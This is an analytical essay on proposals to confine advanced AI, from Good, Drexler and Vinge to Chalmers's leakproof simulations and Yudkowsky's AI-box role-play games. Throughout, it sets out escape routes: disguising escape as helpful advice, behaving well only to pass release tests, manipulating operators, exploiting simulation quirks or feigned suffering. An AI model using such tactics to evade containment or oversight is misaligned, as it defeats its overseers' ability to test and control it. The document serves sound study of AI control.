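In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than they can, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage usually leave out this condition. They also leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early, which would make it unsafe never to build one.

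The condition assumes that people do not already know how to control the machine, since otherwise they would not need to ask. It also assumes that the machine knows a method that works and is willing to reveal it, and that people will understand the method, tell it from a false one, and apply it in time. Docility provides only the willingness. Relying on the machine's answer would be like the customer in Lampson's example asking the tax service to write the rules for its own confinement.

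The condition is also nearly circular, because a machine that honestly explains how to restrain it is already under control in the way that matters most. A machine that is docile when first switched on could avoid this problem by giving people a method that also restrains its more capable successors. But Good does not show that a docile machine would design docile successors, or that people would get the method before the successors arrived.

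Good sought safety in machines' aims rather than in barriers around them. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had already described the explosion and thought it might lead either to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He therefore thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

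Vinge thought Good had described the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. An ultraintelligent machine would not be a human tool, Vinge wrote, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison has a weakness, because rabbits did not design people or choose their goals, whereas Good hoped that designers would choose the goals of machines. It works better as a warning against expecting machines to be docile without designing them to be.

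### What Drexler proposed

Vinge summarised Drexler as arguing that people could constrain superhuman machines by rules or by physical confinement, and so examine and use their results safely. Drexler did argue in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people could make AI trustworthy, but the sealed containers in the book are for a different technology.

Drexler's main subject was the assembler, a molecular machine that would build objects atom by atom, including copies of itself. Assemblers that copied themselves without limit might destroy all life, so Drexler wanted researchers to experiment with them in sealed laboratories. Each laboratory would be the size of a thumb, with a working space inside no wider than a human hair. Layers of sensors and a shell of diamond composite would surround the space, and a charge would burn the contents if anything broke through. An engineer would direct the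 assemblers from a computer outside and watch the results on screen. After a public safety review of a design, assemblers limited to making approved products could build it in the outside world.

The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, later restated the idea. It compared a wall one centimetre thick around a device a thousandth of a millimetre across to a wall kilometres thick around a person, and said a researcher could get nothing out of the laboratory "except for information".

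The sealed laboratory is safe because an assembler has to get out physically to do damage, whereas Lampson's confined service can do harm only by letting information out. If an AI ran inside the laboratory, the walls would contain its hardware but not its output. Drexler never suggested this use. Simple self-copying machines seemed easy to contain partly because they would have no intelligence and nobody would design them to escape. Drexler did not think any fixed wall could withstand "large-scale, organized malice".

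For AI, Drexler relied mainly on redundancy. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, had shown that several programmers could write the same program independently, run all the versions at once and have them vote on the answer, so that an error in one version did little harm. Drexler expected AI systems to work in a similar way, with some parts proposing ideas and others rejecting those that were false or unethical. Whole systems would also check and balance one another. Only some systems had to be trustworthy, provided they could help people plan precautions for the rest. This is a weaker requirement than Good's, because the helpful machine need not be the one people are worried about.

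Drexler's book therefore argues more for rules and mutual checking than for sealing AI in. In his summary, Vinge combines the sealed laboratory, whose results are examined, with the superhuman machines of other chapters. The combined proposal is still worth testing because it is roughly what later writers mean by confining an oracle, but the idea of physically confining such machines comes as much from Vinge as from Drexler.

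Drexler also saw speed as an advantage for safety, because machines that think a million times faster than people would have more time for second thoughts. He based the figure on a comparison between brains and electronics. Synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, respond in thousandths of a second, and experimental electronic switches were already a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres a second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. Drexler used the smaller ratio as a crude estimate for a machine built like a brain.

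Such a machine might be a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, drawing fifteen megawatts and boiling three tons of cooling water a minute. Every ten seconds it would do as much design work as an engineer does in a year of eight-hour days.

### A prisoner with years to think

Vinge used the same ratio to argue that confinement would fail. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner could, over years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

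The argument has six steps, of which Vinge left the third and fifth unstated:

1. The confined mind thinks about a million times faster than its masters.
2. The masters keep a channel open, because they want its results.
3. The confined mind wants to get out.
4. With years to prepare, it can devise advice that is helpful, or looks it, and that would also free it.
5. The masters follow the advice without noticing this effect in time.
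6. Physical confinement therefore fails.

Suppose the masters ask how to reduce the electricity their computers use, and the machine designs a controller for the cooling system. The controller saves money, but it also connects the machine to equipment that the masters had kept separate. The machine delivers the design through the legitimate channel, in answer to a question the masters chose. Lampson's masking rule would not prevent this, because people who need advice cannot determine its content in advance.

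Vinge concluded that confinement was "intrinsically impractical", which is weaker than saying it is impossible. His argument applies only to masters who act on what the machine tells them.

Vinge also published a slightly changed version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), in *Whole Earth Review*. In that version, the prisoner comes up with "a way to escape" instead of helpful advice. This wording covers more routes, including flaws in the container itself, but gives the reader less reason to believe that one exists. The original wording identifies a specific route, the machine's advice, that the masters cannot close without giving up the machine's usefulness.

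### How much the speed buys

At a millionfold speed-up, one minute outside is about 1.9 years inside. An ordinary reader outside still reads about 250 words a minute.

| Time outside | Time inside | Words one person can read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 12 days | 4 |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years | 250 |
| 1 hour | 114 years | 15,000 |
| 1 day | 2,700 years | 120,000 |
| 3 weeks | 57,000 years | 2.5 million |

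The last two rows assume that the reader works eight hours a day.

Speed therefore gives the prisoner more time to prepare each word, but doesn't increase the number of words a person can read. A reader spends about a quarter of a second on each word, which gives the prisoner nearly three days to consider the next one. A 1,000-word memo takes four minutes to read, or 7.6 years of the prisoner's time. More readers could get through more words in total, but the masters decide how many people read the output.

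The same delay limits what the prisoner can learn. If the masters take an hour to answer a question, the prisoner waits 114 years. It can analyse each answer exhaustively, but in a day of conversation it gets no more answers than a prisoner who thinks at human speed. Trial and error that depends on people's reactions would go no faster either.

Experiments on the physical world are harder still for a confined mind. Drexler expected the need for experiments to slow fast engineering machines only slightly, because their molecular equipment could carry out a million motions a second. A confined mind has no such equipment. It can calculate what a device should do, but it has to ask someone outside to build one to check the calculation.

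Step 4 still holds despite these limits if the prisoner already has enough information, or can get it from a few replies. How much it needs depends partly on what kind of machine it is. Drexler distinguished technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with human minds, and thought an advanced engineering system might be easier to build than a machine that could pass for a person. A prisoner in a house already knows what people want and what they overlook. An engineering system that knew nothing about its operators might find it much harder to disguise a means of escape as a helpful design, though it could still exploit a technical flaw they were likely to miss. Drexler's warning that a machine might persuade people to give it more information and ability was about social AI.

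The masters might also control how fast the prisoner thinks. Vinge treated that speed as fixed, but whoever supplies the power and cooling for a computer can usually run it more slowly. At human speed, the prisoner would have only one minute to plan for each minute that passed outside, but it would also do only one minute's work in that time, so a human-level mind would be about as useful as one more employee. Running it faster would get the masters' work done sooner but also give the prisoner more time to plan.

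### Fast minds and better minds

Vinge called a mind that is only faster than a human one "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be more than a human-equivalent mind running at a higher clock speed, though Vinge found it hard to say precisely what it would be like. To show that the difference was profound, he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. At a millionfold speed-up, those thousand years would take less than nine hours.

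The dog example also shows a limit of the house argument. If opening a locked door takes human insight, a fast dog will stay behind it however long it thinks. Speed alone frees a prisoner only when a slower mind of the same quality could eventually find the escape, so a container that no person could think a way out of would also hold a faster person. The house argument seems convincing because readers can imagine themselves finding the way out.

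Extra time may eventually stop helping, even for a human mind. Vinge thought a weakly superhuman mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Later, writing about immortality, he said that a mind whose capacity never grows would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. At a millionfold speed-up, a mind would live through 3,000 years in about 26 hours of outside time. If the tape-loop guess is right, most of the 57,000 years in the table would add little to the prisoner's plan.

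Operators could shorten the AI's preparation by restarting the machine from a saved copy after every answer, which would apply Lampson's rule that a confined program must be memoryless. The AI could not then use one question to plan for the next unless the operators passed its notes along. A question that takes a minute to answer would still give it 1.9 years to think.

Vinge offered no separate argument about physical confinement for strong superhumanity. Readers can infer that if a merely faster mind could escape, a better one certainly could, but that inference depends on the weaker case and its assumption that a way out exists. They could also argue directly that a better mind would find routes no human could conceive of. However, people cannot describe those routes or imagine themselves in the prisoner's place, so the example of being locked in a house no longer supports the argument.

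### Safe rules and unsafe rivals

Vinge's second argument is about rules built into the mind, like the laws that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey. He thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them. Even if such rules worked, he argued, competition would lead people to develop unrestricted machines, which would be more capable and more dangerous.

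The conclusion rests on Vinge's claim, made elsewhere in the essay, that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it only ensures someone else gets it first. Drexler agreed that a local ban would only let others take the lead, but he concluded that the democracies, already ahead in most areas of technology, should keep a lead large enough to proceed with caution.

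The two writers therefore disagreed about whether the leading developer could take precautions and still keep its lead. Drexler admitted that redundancy makes systems heavier, more expensive and less efficient, but expected molecular manufacturing to make most things so cheap that people could bear the cost. If precautions slow a developer's work by a quarter, a two-year lead lets it keep them for some time before a rival catches up, but with a two-month lead it will soon have to drop them or lose the lead.

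Competition also matters because a machine is "inferior" only in comparison with a rival's. Vinge called Asimov's dream a wonderful one and described a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities that could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. Such a machine would be very useful even if an unrestricted one could do twice as much. Its owner would have reason to remove the rules only if a rival could gain a decisive advantage from the difference, which might happen in a war but not in the search for a medical treatment.

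The same reasoning applies to physical barriers. An organisation that checks every answer from a confined machine will work more slowly than one that connects its machine to its factories. Even a container that never leaked could therefore fail to protect anyone if somebody else left a dangerous machine unconfined.

### Prisons, walls and machine guards

Prisons are an obvious objection to the house argument. They usually hold their inmates, who often outnumber the guards and may be cleverer. If people can confine others who think faster than they do, a machine's intelligence alone doesn't prove that it will escape.

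A prison can do its job even if the guards ignore everything the inmates suggest, but the operators of a confined AI gain nothing from its work unless they use what it tells them. The gap in ability between guards and prisoners is also small, since both are human and think at about the same speed. And people have had centuries to learn from prison escapes, while the first container for a superhuman machine would have no such history. The machine's good behaviour inside it would be weak evidence that it was safe to release, since a machine that expected to go free after passing its tests would have reason to pass them.

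Walls and locks work better than guards against a prisoner who thinks fast, because guards can tire or be persuaded. Suppose a door has a six-digit code and accepts one attempt a minute. An ordinary prisoner would need up to 1.9 years to try every code. A prisoner who thinks a million times faster would need just as long, because the lock limits the rate of attempts, and would experience that time as up to 1.9 million years.

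Thinking speed helps a confined program escape when it can look for flaws by reasoning instead of by testing the barrier. Software barriers are vulnerable because a program that has a copy of its container's code can study it in private for as long as it runs, and may deduce a flaw. A disconnected cable has no code to study, but it also keeps the program from sending answers to its users.

Guards can also be machines. An automatic filter that inspects every output can run as fast as the confined AI without lapses in attention, but it catches only what its designers thought to look for. An intelligent guard could recognise new tricks. If people let it block answers without their approval, it would also remove the millionfold speed gap on which Vinge's argument depends. Drexler thought AI systems could control other AI systems, and pointed out that institutions such as courts already restrain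 other institutions. These examples make the idea plausible, but in each of them the two sides have broadly similar ability.

Drexler's redundancy would help here if the guards failed independently. Suppose each of three guards misses one dangerous answer in a hundred. All three will miss the same answer only once in a million times if their mistakes are unrelated, but they may do so once in a hundred if they share a design flaw. Even with well-separated designs, the one-in-a-million figure is unreliable, because an intelligent prisoner can use its extra time to search for an answer that all three would pass, rather than producing dangerous answers at random.

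Drexler recognised this difficulty in a related case, the design of automatic defences against hostile self-copying machines. Such defences must cope with any threat that intelligent opponents can devise, which is harder than coping with nature or clumsy users. Drexler proposed developing them through contests in sealed laboratories, where engineers, hackers, hobbyists and automated design systems would attack one another's prototypes. A similar contest could expose weaknesses in a guard, but only those that the available attackers could find.

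## Chalmers's leakproof singularity

Vinge's prisoner knows that it is confined and has some idea of who is confining it. Chalmers considered hiding both facts from an AI. An AI that had spent its whole existence in a simulated world, and had never heard of the people running it, would have no obvious reason to plan an escape or prepare advice for anyone outside.

Chalmers proposed the idea as part of his answer to how people could improve their chances of a good outcome if machines came to far surpass them. He distinguished internal constraints, which shape an AI's own abilities and values, from external constraints, which govern its relations with people. Designers might try to give an AI benign values, but he thought they would still want to check the result before letting it act freely, and external constraints are meant to make that check safe.

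### A world with no red pill

The proposal has five steps:

1. Build the first AI and AI+ systems in a virtual world, a simulated environment inside a computer, and not in robots. A robot competes with people for space and energy and can injure them. The inhabitants of a simulation can do as they like there without acting directly on anything outside.
2. Choose the laws of that world so that no action inside it leads out.
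3. Let the inhabitants design more intelligent successors, perhaps over many generations and in principle up to AI++.
4. Watch how they behave, and how their internal processing works, in many different environments.
5. If they prove benign, remove the barriers in stages. Allow limited communication first, then connect the systems to machinery in the outside world and let them change their own code.

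Chalmers called the ideal version, from which nothing leaks out, the leakproof singularity. By "singularity" he meant the intelligence explosion that Good had described.

The second step rules out what Chalmers called red pills, after the pill that lets people leave a simulation in the film *The Matrix*. A simulated world has no red pill if no combination of its inhabitants' actions can change anything except the simulation's own data. Real software often contains red pills by accident, such as a programming error that lets an unusual sequence of moves write to the wrong part of the computer's memory. Chalmers's arguments apply even to a world whose software is perfect, because the leaks he worried about pass through the people watching it.

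### Why a perfect seal would be pointless

Chalmers wrote that a truly leakproof singularity was "impossible, or at least pointless". His argument that it would be pointless is the simpler of the two:

1. A confined AI is useful or interesting to people only if it affects them.
2. It cannot affect them unless they at least observe its world.
3. Observing that world lets information out.
4. A leakproof world lets nothing out, including information.
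5. A leakproof world is therefore no use to the people who built it.

The premises are hard to deny. Someone might run a world purely for the benefit of its inhabitants, which would make it worthwhile even if it were useless to anyone outside. But that person would never find out whether the inhabitants had benefited.

But Chalmers's argument rules out only total isolation for simulated worlds. Lampson had already found total isolation impractical for ordinary programs, and went on to ask which exchanges a customer could permit. Chalmers's argument applies equally to a world that lets out one bit a year and one that broadcasts live video, so it cannot show that either is dangerous.

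In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers said that the greatest danger of leakage came from simulations that someone observes. He suggested that researchers could reduce this danger by leaving millions of simulations running unattended and gathering statistics at the end.

Suppose researchers run 1,000 worlds and learn only whether each world's inhabitants invented farming. They receive at most 1,000 bits, about enough for a 125-character message. But no inhabitant can write that message, because the inhabitants of each world control only one bit and know nothing of the other worlds. The results could be valuable to a scientist, but it is hard to see how they could persuade anyone to release an AI. The fact that some information gets out therefore does not imply that enough gets out to cause a release.

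A safety test is different because researchers use its result to decide whether to release the system. A single bit meaning "benign" is then enough to get the system released, and an AI can produce that bit if it can behave well for as long as the test lasts. The danger of a small leak therefore depends on what people have decided to do in response to it.

### Why a superintelligence would get out

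The argument for impossibility concerns an AI++ and the people observing it:

1. People outside the simulation are able to release the AI++.
2. They communicate with it, or at least watch it.
3. It wants to leave.
4. It understands people well enough to work out what would make them release it.
5. It therefore does whatever that is, and they let it out.

Chalmers suggested that a system able to converse could describe the diseases it would cure and the poverty it would end, and point out how many people might die in the coming days while its listeners hesitated. A system that could not talk to anyone but had read human texts could still put on a performance. It might, for example, build a society that looked after its weakest members, then let it approach a disaster that only outside help could prevent.

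The first premise would be false if the builders left out every means of release, but they cannot do so completely, because the AI is data that anyone with full access to the computer can copy to another machine. Builders could make release slow or require many people to agree to it. But Chalmers expected them to want the option of release, since many of the benefits of AI+ may depend on giving it access to the world. He was also unsure about Yampolskiy's later view that nobody should ever release such a system.

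The third premise assumes that AI systems have goals and preferences, which Chalmers acknowledged might be a kind of anthropomorphism. His conclusion about a superintelligence is also conditional: "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will". An AI++ with no desire to escape would stay confined, but its builders would be unwise to rely on it lacking that desire.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Chalmers thought that an AI++ could reverse-engineer human psychology and that finding the right thing to say would then be straightforward. He gave little support for this beyond a footnote to Yudkowsky's role-play experiments. Understanding an opponent perfectly does not guarantee that a winning move exists. For example, a superintelligence playing noughts and crosses can do no better than draw against a child who makes no mistakes.

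The more messages an AI can send, the more likely it is that one of them would sway its reader. A message of 100 letters and spaces can take more than 10¹⁴⁰ forms, so at least one would plausibly sway a particular reader, and in a long conversation the AI could adjust to each reply. If researchers read only one bit about farming, the AI has at most two possible messages. The premise that a winning move exists is therefore much more convincing for conversation than for narrow observation.

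The comparison with a mouse in Chalmers's definition of AI++ gives the argument some intuitive support, since people lure mice into traps without talking to them. But a mousetrap works because people know what mice eat, and someone who knew nothing about mice would have to guess what to use as bait.

### Information leaking in

Chalmers concluded that builders have to stop information from leaking in as well as stop the AI systems from getting out. They should not communicate with the inhabitants of the simulated world or give them any information about people, because the secret to protect is what the observers are like. Lampson had no such rule. The secrets in his example were the customer's salary data, so it made no difference to the customer if the tax service held a lot of information about its owner.

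In Goguen and Meseguer's terms, the people outside must be noninterfering with the inhabitants, which means that nothing the outsiders do after the simulation starts may change what the inhabitants see. The outsiders may read whatever they like, as long as reading it changes nothing inside. Unlike a ban on information getting out, this rule does not make the simulation useless.

Noninterference covers only what happens after the simulation starts, and by then its builders have already left traces in the design. If a simulated world were exactly 4,294,967,296 of its smallest units of length across, its physicists might notice that this number is 2³² and suspect that its makers counted in binary. Chalmers advised builders to minimize such quirks and any other hints of design. He joked about an "unintelligent design" movement inside the simulation that would look for evidence of the creators'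 weaknesses.

Builders are badly placed to find these quirks because they must anticipate what a much more intelligent mind would notice. Readers raised this point in comments on *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (Wood 2009), an account of a 2009 talk by Chalmers written by David Wood, a writer on future technology. Martin Budden recalled the security expert Bruce Schneier's maxim that anyone can design a cipher they cannot break themselves. Another reader, gwern, noted that programs have often detected that they were running in a virtual machine. Gwern also expected that a world complex enough to produce an AI would need constant data and maintenance from outside, which would break the rule against interference after the start.

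People disagree about how much an AI++ could learn from a few hints. In Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008), people on Earth see stars brighten and dim by a factor of exactly 256 and recognise a message in binary. In Arthur Frost's adaptation, they spend millions of years of their own time studying the aliens who run their world, then exploit flaws in the aliens' systems to escape. According to a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, the claim behind the story is that a large enough team could deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture.

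The blogger titotal disputes a stronger version, in which a superintelligence sees only three frames of a falling apple and assigns a high probability to Newton's theory of gravity. One reason to doubt this is that any three positions at equal intervals fit some constant acceleration exactly, so three frames cannot test whether the acceleration is constant. A fourth frame could, but it still would not show that the force depends on the masses of the apple and the Earth.

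Even if an AI correctly inferred something about its builders' computers, that would not be enough for it to escape. Chalmers's argument that leakproofing is impossible requires the AI to know things like what its builders pity or fear, which it could not learn from the fact that they count in binary. He replied to this sort of doubt by suggesting that an AI++ might try strategies on the mere possibility that somebody had designed its world.

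One such strategy is familiar from religion. Jake Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), a proposal for testing AI in simulated worlds, points out that an agent who believes life is a test with later rewards has a reason to behave well whatever it really values. The agent can believe this without any evidence about its makers. Cannell therefore thought it would be harder to keep religions of divine judgement out of a simulation than to stop its inhabitants from hacking their way out. A false belief in judgement would not breach the simulation's security, but it could lead an agent to behave well enough to be granted access under Chalmers's procedure.

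### Systems trained on human writing

Chalmers thought an AI++ with access to human texts could easily model much of human psychology. In 2010, he could suppose that builders might withhold those texts. But large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from a vast corpus of human writing, as The Transmitter's *Digital humans in a virtual world* notes. The information has therefore leaked into such a model before anyone confines it, and disconnecting the model from the network afterwards does not remove that information.

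Filtering the training text would help only a little. Removing books on computing might give a model less information about its container, but it would still learn how people persuade one another from novels, letters and advertisements. If the developers removed those too, the model would have little text left to learn the language from.

Chalmers's claim about texts concerns AI++, so it does not imply that every language model can talk its way out. A weaker system may know a lot about people without being able to predict what a particular observer will do. But it no longer has the ignorance of people that was supposed to protect its observers. It may know that people test AI systems and what they hope to see.

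Cannell's proposal shows what keeping the rule would involve. Agents would grow up in a "simbox" (simulation sandbox) set in a low-technology fantasy world, with no words for computation or simulation. Magic would replace technology, so the agents would still have hard problems to solve and dangerous powers to use or refuse. If an agent offered little benefit for its risk, researchers would extract only a score from the simbox, or nothing.

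Cannell thought such agents would pose almost no risk of escape, however capable their design, because ability depends on knowledge. An Einstein-level genius raised in a village in about 400 BCE might at best become a Plato, and would more likely become a farmer. Cannell advised against running the same test on a somewhat superhuman AI that had absorbed much of the internet, because it could be hard to contain and its awareness of the simulation could spoil the test.

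The obvious drawback is that an agent that knows nothing of science can't help with it. Cannell proposed testing a design and training method in the simbox, then using the same design to train another system outside it, which would require roughly one extra training run. But the system trained outside would have human knowledge that the tested systems lacked, and simbox tests cannot show whether that knowledge changes how the design behaves towards people.

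### How long the approximation lasts

Chalmers called the leakproof singularity an unattainable ideal, but he did not abandon it. He thought people who avoided red pills and communication could reasonably expect at least an initial period in which to observe AI and AI+ systems without giving them control over the outside world. He considered this approach almost certainly safer than building AI into robots, so he recommended it.

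His argument for impossibility is much weaker when applied to these earlier systems. An AI that only matches an average human need not be better at manipulating its observers than they are at resisting. Con artists deceive people without being superhuman, but they know their victims and can usually speak to them. Chalmers thought an AI+ could presumably say many things that would convince people to give it access. His optimism about AI+ therefore depends on people not talking to it, but his plan lifts that restriction once the system appears benign.

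The initial period also ends if the inhabitants produce an AI++, so observers need to anticipate this. Chalmers suggested that the time to decide might be when the inhabitants start designing systems as intelligent as themselves. Observers could find that moment difficult to recognise if they understand little of what the inhabitants are building.

Chalmers did not rely on confinement alone. Three of his seven maxims concern it, and these are to build AI in virtual worlds, avoid red pills and minimise input. The other four are to start with AI based on human brains if possible, to give any other AI values friendly to humans, to make the first systems averse to creating successors, and to go slowly. These four matter because a successful test covers only the systems tested. He warned that even an AI with good values might create a successor without them, for example in an emergency that left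 no time to get the successor's values right.

### Computing power and the off switch

The computer running a virtual world limits how fast that world can run and how capable its inhabitants can become. Simulating something like an entire physical world, or a brain down to its microscopic physics, would take enormous processing power.

Chalmers also considered a design that would need less computing power. As in many existing virtual worlds, one process would simulate a simple physical environment and separate processes would run the minds. The inhabitants would have bodies but would find no working brains inside them. He expected them to become dualists, believing that the mind is separate from the physical world, which would be more or less true of them.

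This design also makes it harder for the inhabitants to improve themselves, because they cannot find the processes that produce their thoughts. They might build computers inside the simulation and develop AI on those, but they would again face the first design's limits on speed. Chalmers said that builders who wanted self-improvement would have to give the inhabitants special access to their own processes. This access would conflict with his advice to hide signs of design, since a mind that can read and rewrite its own program has good evidence that it is software.

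Chalmers saw some advantage in slow self-improvement, despite its drawbacks. If the computer cannot support an intelligence explosion, researchers can study early systems without worrying that one will begin.

If researchers decided that the inhabitants were dangerous and switched the simulation off, Chalmers argued, this would be a form of genocide if the inhabitants were conscious. He took the possibility of their consciousness seriously because he believed that a system with the same computational structure as a human brain would also have the important inner aspects of a mind. He proposed instead to leave the inhabitants in isolation, slow the simulation's clock, and work on different systems in other virtual worlds.

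Slowing a simulated world's clock does its inhabitants no harm they could notice, because their thoughts slow down with everything around them. At a millionth of normal speed, a year outside would be about 32 seconds inside, which is hard to distinguish from a pause. Cannell proposed saving agents to disk for possible revival, and estimated that storing ten terabytes would cost roughly $100 a year. Both policies avoid destroying the inhabitants, but leave them dependent on someone continuing to pay for the computer or the disk.

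The moral objection also affects security, because observers who believe the inhabitants are conscious have a reason to care about them, and an AI++ could exploit this by appearing to suffer. An observer who felt nothing for the inhabitants would be harder to manipulate in this way but more willing to kill them.

### From the 2009 talk to the article

Chalmers had presented the leakproof singularity on 3 October 2009 at the Singularity Summit in New York. When he announced the article in 2010, he described it as a written version of the talk. Wood recorded four rules from the talk: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no red pills, allow no external input, and go slowly. He also quoted Chalmers as saying that "the key to controllable singularity is preventing information from leaking in". Another blogger's summary, *David Chalmers* (2009), likewise mentions closed worlds and a rule against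 talking to the AIs.

Chalmers is less confident in the article than in Wood's account of the talk. In Wood's account, a simulated world was the safest route to AI++ and a way to control the effects of the intelligence explosion. In the article, inward leaks are one of the reasons an AI++ will almost certainly get out, and the method offers real hope only for earlier systems. Some of this doubt may have been in the talk, because Darren Reynolds, another of Wood's readers, replied to Budden that Chalmers had made much the same point, that a leakproof simulation would be very difficult and also pointless.

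Budden also objected to a reported plan to "terminate undesirable intelligences", and found the idea of caging an intelligence repugnant. Wood answered that people would feel a similar unease about any method of improving AI, and thought the unease was a reason to reflect more while improving AI. According to Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), the talk left open whether shutting down the systems would be genocide. The article says it would be if they were conscious.

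Chalmers also relied more on evolution in the talk than in the article. He said simulated evolution was "where my money is", and Popular Science reported that builders would adjust the world to favour traits friendly to humans and drive hostile ones to extinction. In the article, he still allows for this kind of selection but warns that systems evolved to reproduce are not especially likely to defer to another species.

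Selection also lets information in. If the builders choose one of 1,024 candidates to found each generation, each choice can carry up to ten bits about their preferences. Over 1,000 generations, up to 10,000 bits would shape the survivors, which would be good at whatever pleased the builders even though nobody had ever spoken to them.

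## The human operator as a way out

Most proposals for confining an AI are simpler than Chalmers's simulated worlds. Someone types questions and reads the answers, and that person or a colleague can change what the AI has access to. Yudkowsky argued that "Humans are not secure" and that whoever controls this access would therefore let a sufficiently intelligent AI out, however good the container was.

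The claim is that the AI can find and send at least one message that will lead the operator to give it more access than it had before. Any part of this could be false. A message that would work may exist without the AI being able to identify it, though Chalmers's premise about modelling human psychology is meant to show that it could. Or the AI may know what to say but be unable to say it, because it can only answer yes or no. The same message need not work on everyone, since the AI can adapt to the operator it has.

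An operator might give the AI more access without releasing it, for example by loading another file, extending a session, or running the AI's code on a computer outside the container. Each step could look reasonable by itself and make the next one easier.

In Lampson's terms, an operator who reads the AI's output and can change its access is like an unconfined program that the AI calls, so confinement depends on trusting the operator. The developers of seL4 could prove how their kernel would behave, which nobody can do for a tired or worried person.

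Whether the operator is the weakest part depends on the rest of the system. Exploiting a processor flaw like VMScape doesn't require anyone's consent, so an AI in a badly built container may never have to persuade anyone.

### Yudkowsky's games

In a mailing-list message headed *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that he wanted his role-played test to show people that an AI could manipulate them. They had told him they would keep an AI confined until it convinced them that it was friendly. When he raised this risk, they said they could not imagine anything even a "transhuman" AI could say that would persuade them against their will.

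Yudkowsky played the AI himself. Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, and Yudkowsky promised to pay them $10 and $20 respectively if they kept him in. Both let him out. The players had agreed in advance only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours, and Yudkowsky wrote the full rules afterwards.

Some of those rules make the AI's task harder. The person playing it may not offer the gatekeeper anything real, such as money, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily decides to release the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count. Neither does getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint or an internet connection, even though a real AI could obviously use either to escape. The gatekeeper may refuse for a bad reason or no reason, and may drop out of character.

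Other rules favour the AI. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time and decide without consulting anyone. The AI player dictates the result of any test the gatekeeper runs, including an inspection of the AI's source code. The AI player can also declare that a cure for cancer the gatekeeper demanded has arrived, or that a week the gatekeeper requested to think is over.

The gatekeeper has both the ability and the authority to release the AI, so the game tests whether someone in charge will change their mind rather than whether a guard will disobey orders.

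Yudkowsky later played three more games against people who offered to pay him thousands of dollars if he could get out. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. The gatekeeper who lost reported having started out intending to be indifferent to the money.

*AI Boxing*, a wiki page maintained by LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, also lists 26 games in which Justin Corwin played the AI. Corwin approached the gatekeepers himself and set no time limit, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had come to him. Gatekeepers released both men in many games, but not all. People have kept playing, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is one later gatekeeper's account.

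### What the games can show

Under Yudkowsky's rules, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. When a mailing list reader asked for the transcripts, Yudkowsky replied that people would read them and decide they would not have been convinced. Without the transcripts, he said, people would find it harder to convince themselves that it could not happen to them. He added that he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password", a reference to the password that gives complete control of a computer.

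Secrecy prevents that kind of hindsight, but it also prevents anyone from finding out why the gatekeepers gave in. *about the ai box experiment*, a critical forum post, objects that the game shows only that Yudkowsky can persuade someone to post a message saying they let him out. The gatekeepers knew that there was no AI and that in the first two games a release would cost them at most $20. They may have conceded for reasons that would not sway someone guarding a real machine. However, a real AI could offer benefits that Yudkowsky could only pretend to offer.

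Yampolskiy criticised the experiments as "unscientific and explicitly designed to show impossibility of confinement". Yudkowsky would not have disputed "unscientific", since he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" on his own page. He was answering people who said that nothing could persuade them to release the AI, and a single release refutes that claim even if the rules favour the AI.

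They do matter if someone uses the games to argue that confinement is hopeless. In another message that July, Yudkowsky wrote that more elaborate boxes, such as a sealed laboratory, would be moot if one could clearly demonstrate that "the humans cannot keep the AI in the box". Three releases in five games do not demonstrate this, since two of the humans did keep him in. Their refusals are not evidence that confinement works either, because a superintelligence might succeed where Yudkowsky failed, so no result of the game could count heavily against his view.

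The games also provide almost no evidence of how often gatekeepers give in. Three releases in five games would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95% even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, which they were not. In 2002, Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who proposed confinement as a strategy and could not imagine being persuaded, and the later gatekeepers seemed to him merely curious.

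### Measured persuasion

Recent experiments can measure rates because they use real AI systems, random assignment and control groups. The most direct comparison with skilled people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

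By the researchers' estimates, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average. But the AI usually wrote almost 300 words at a time and replied in less than a second. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words and made it wait a minute and a half, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching, though it still moved opinion by nearly ten points.

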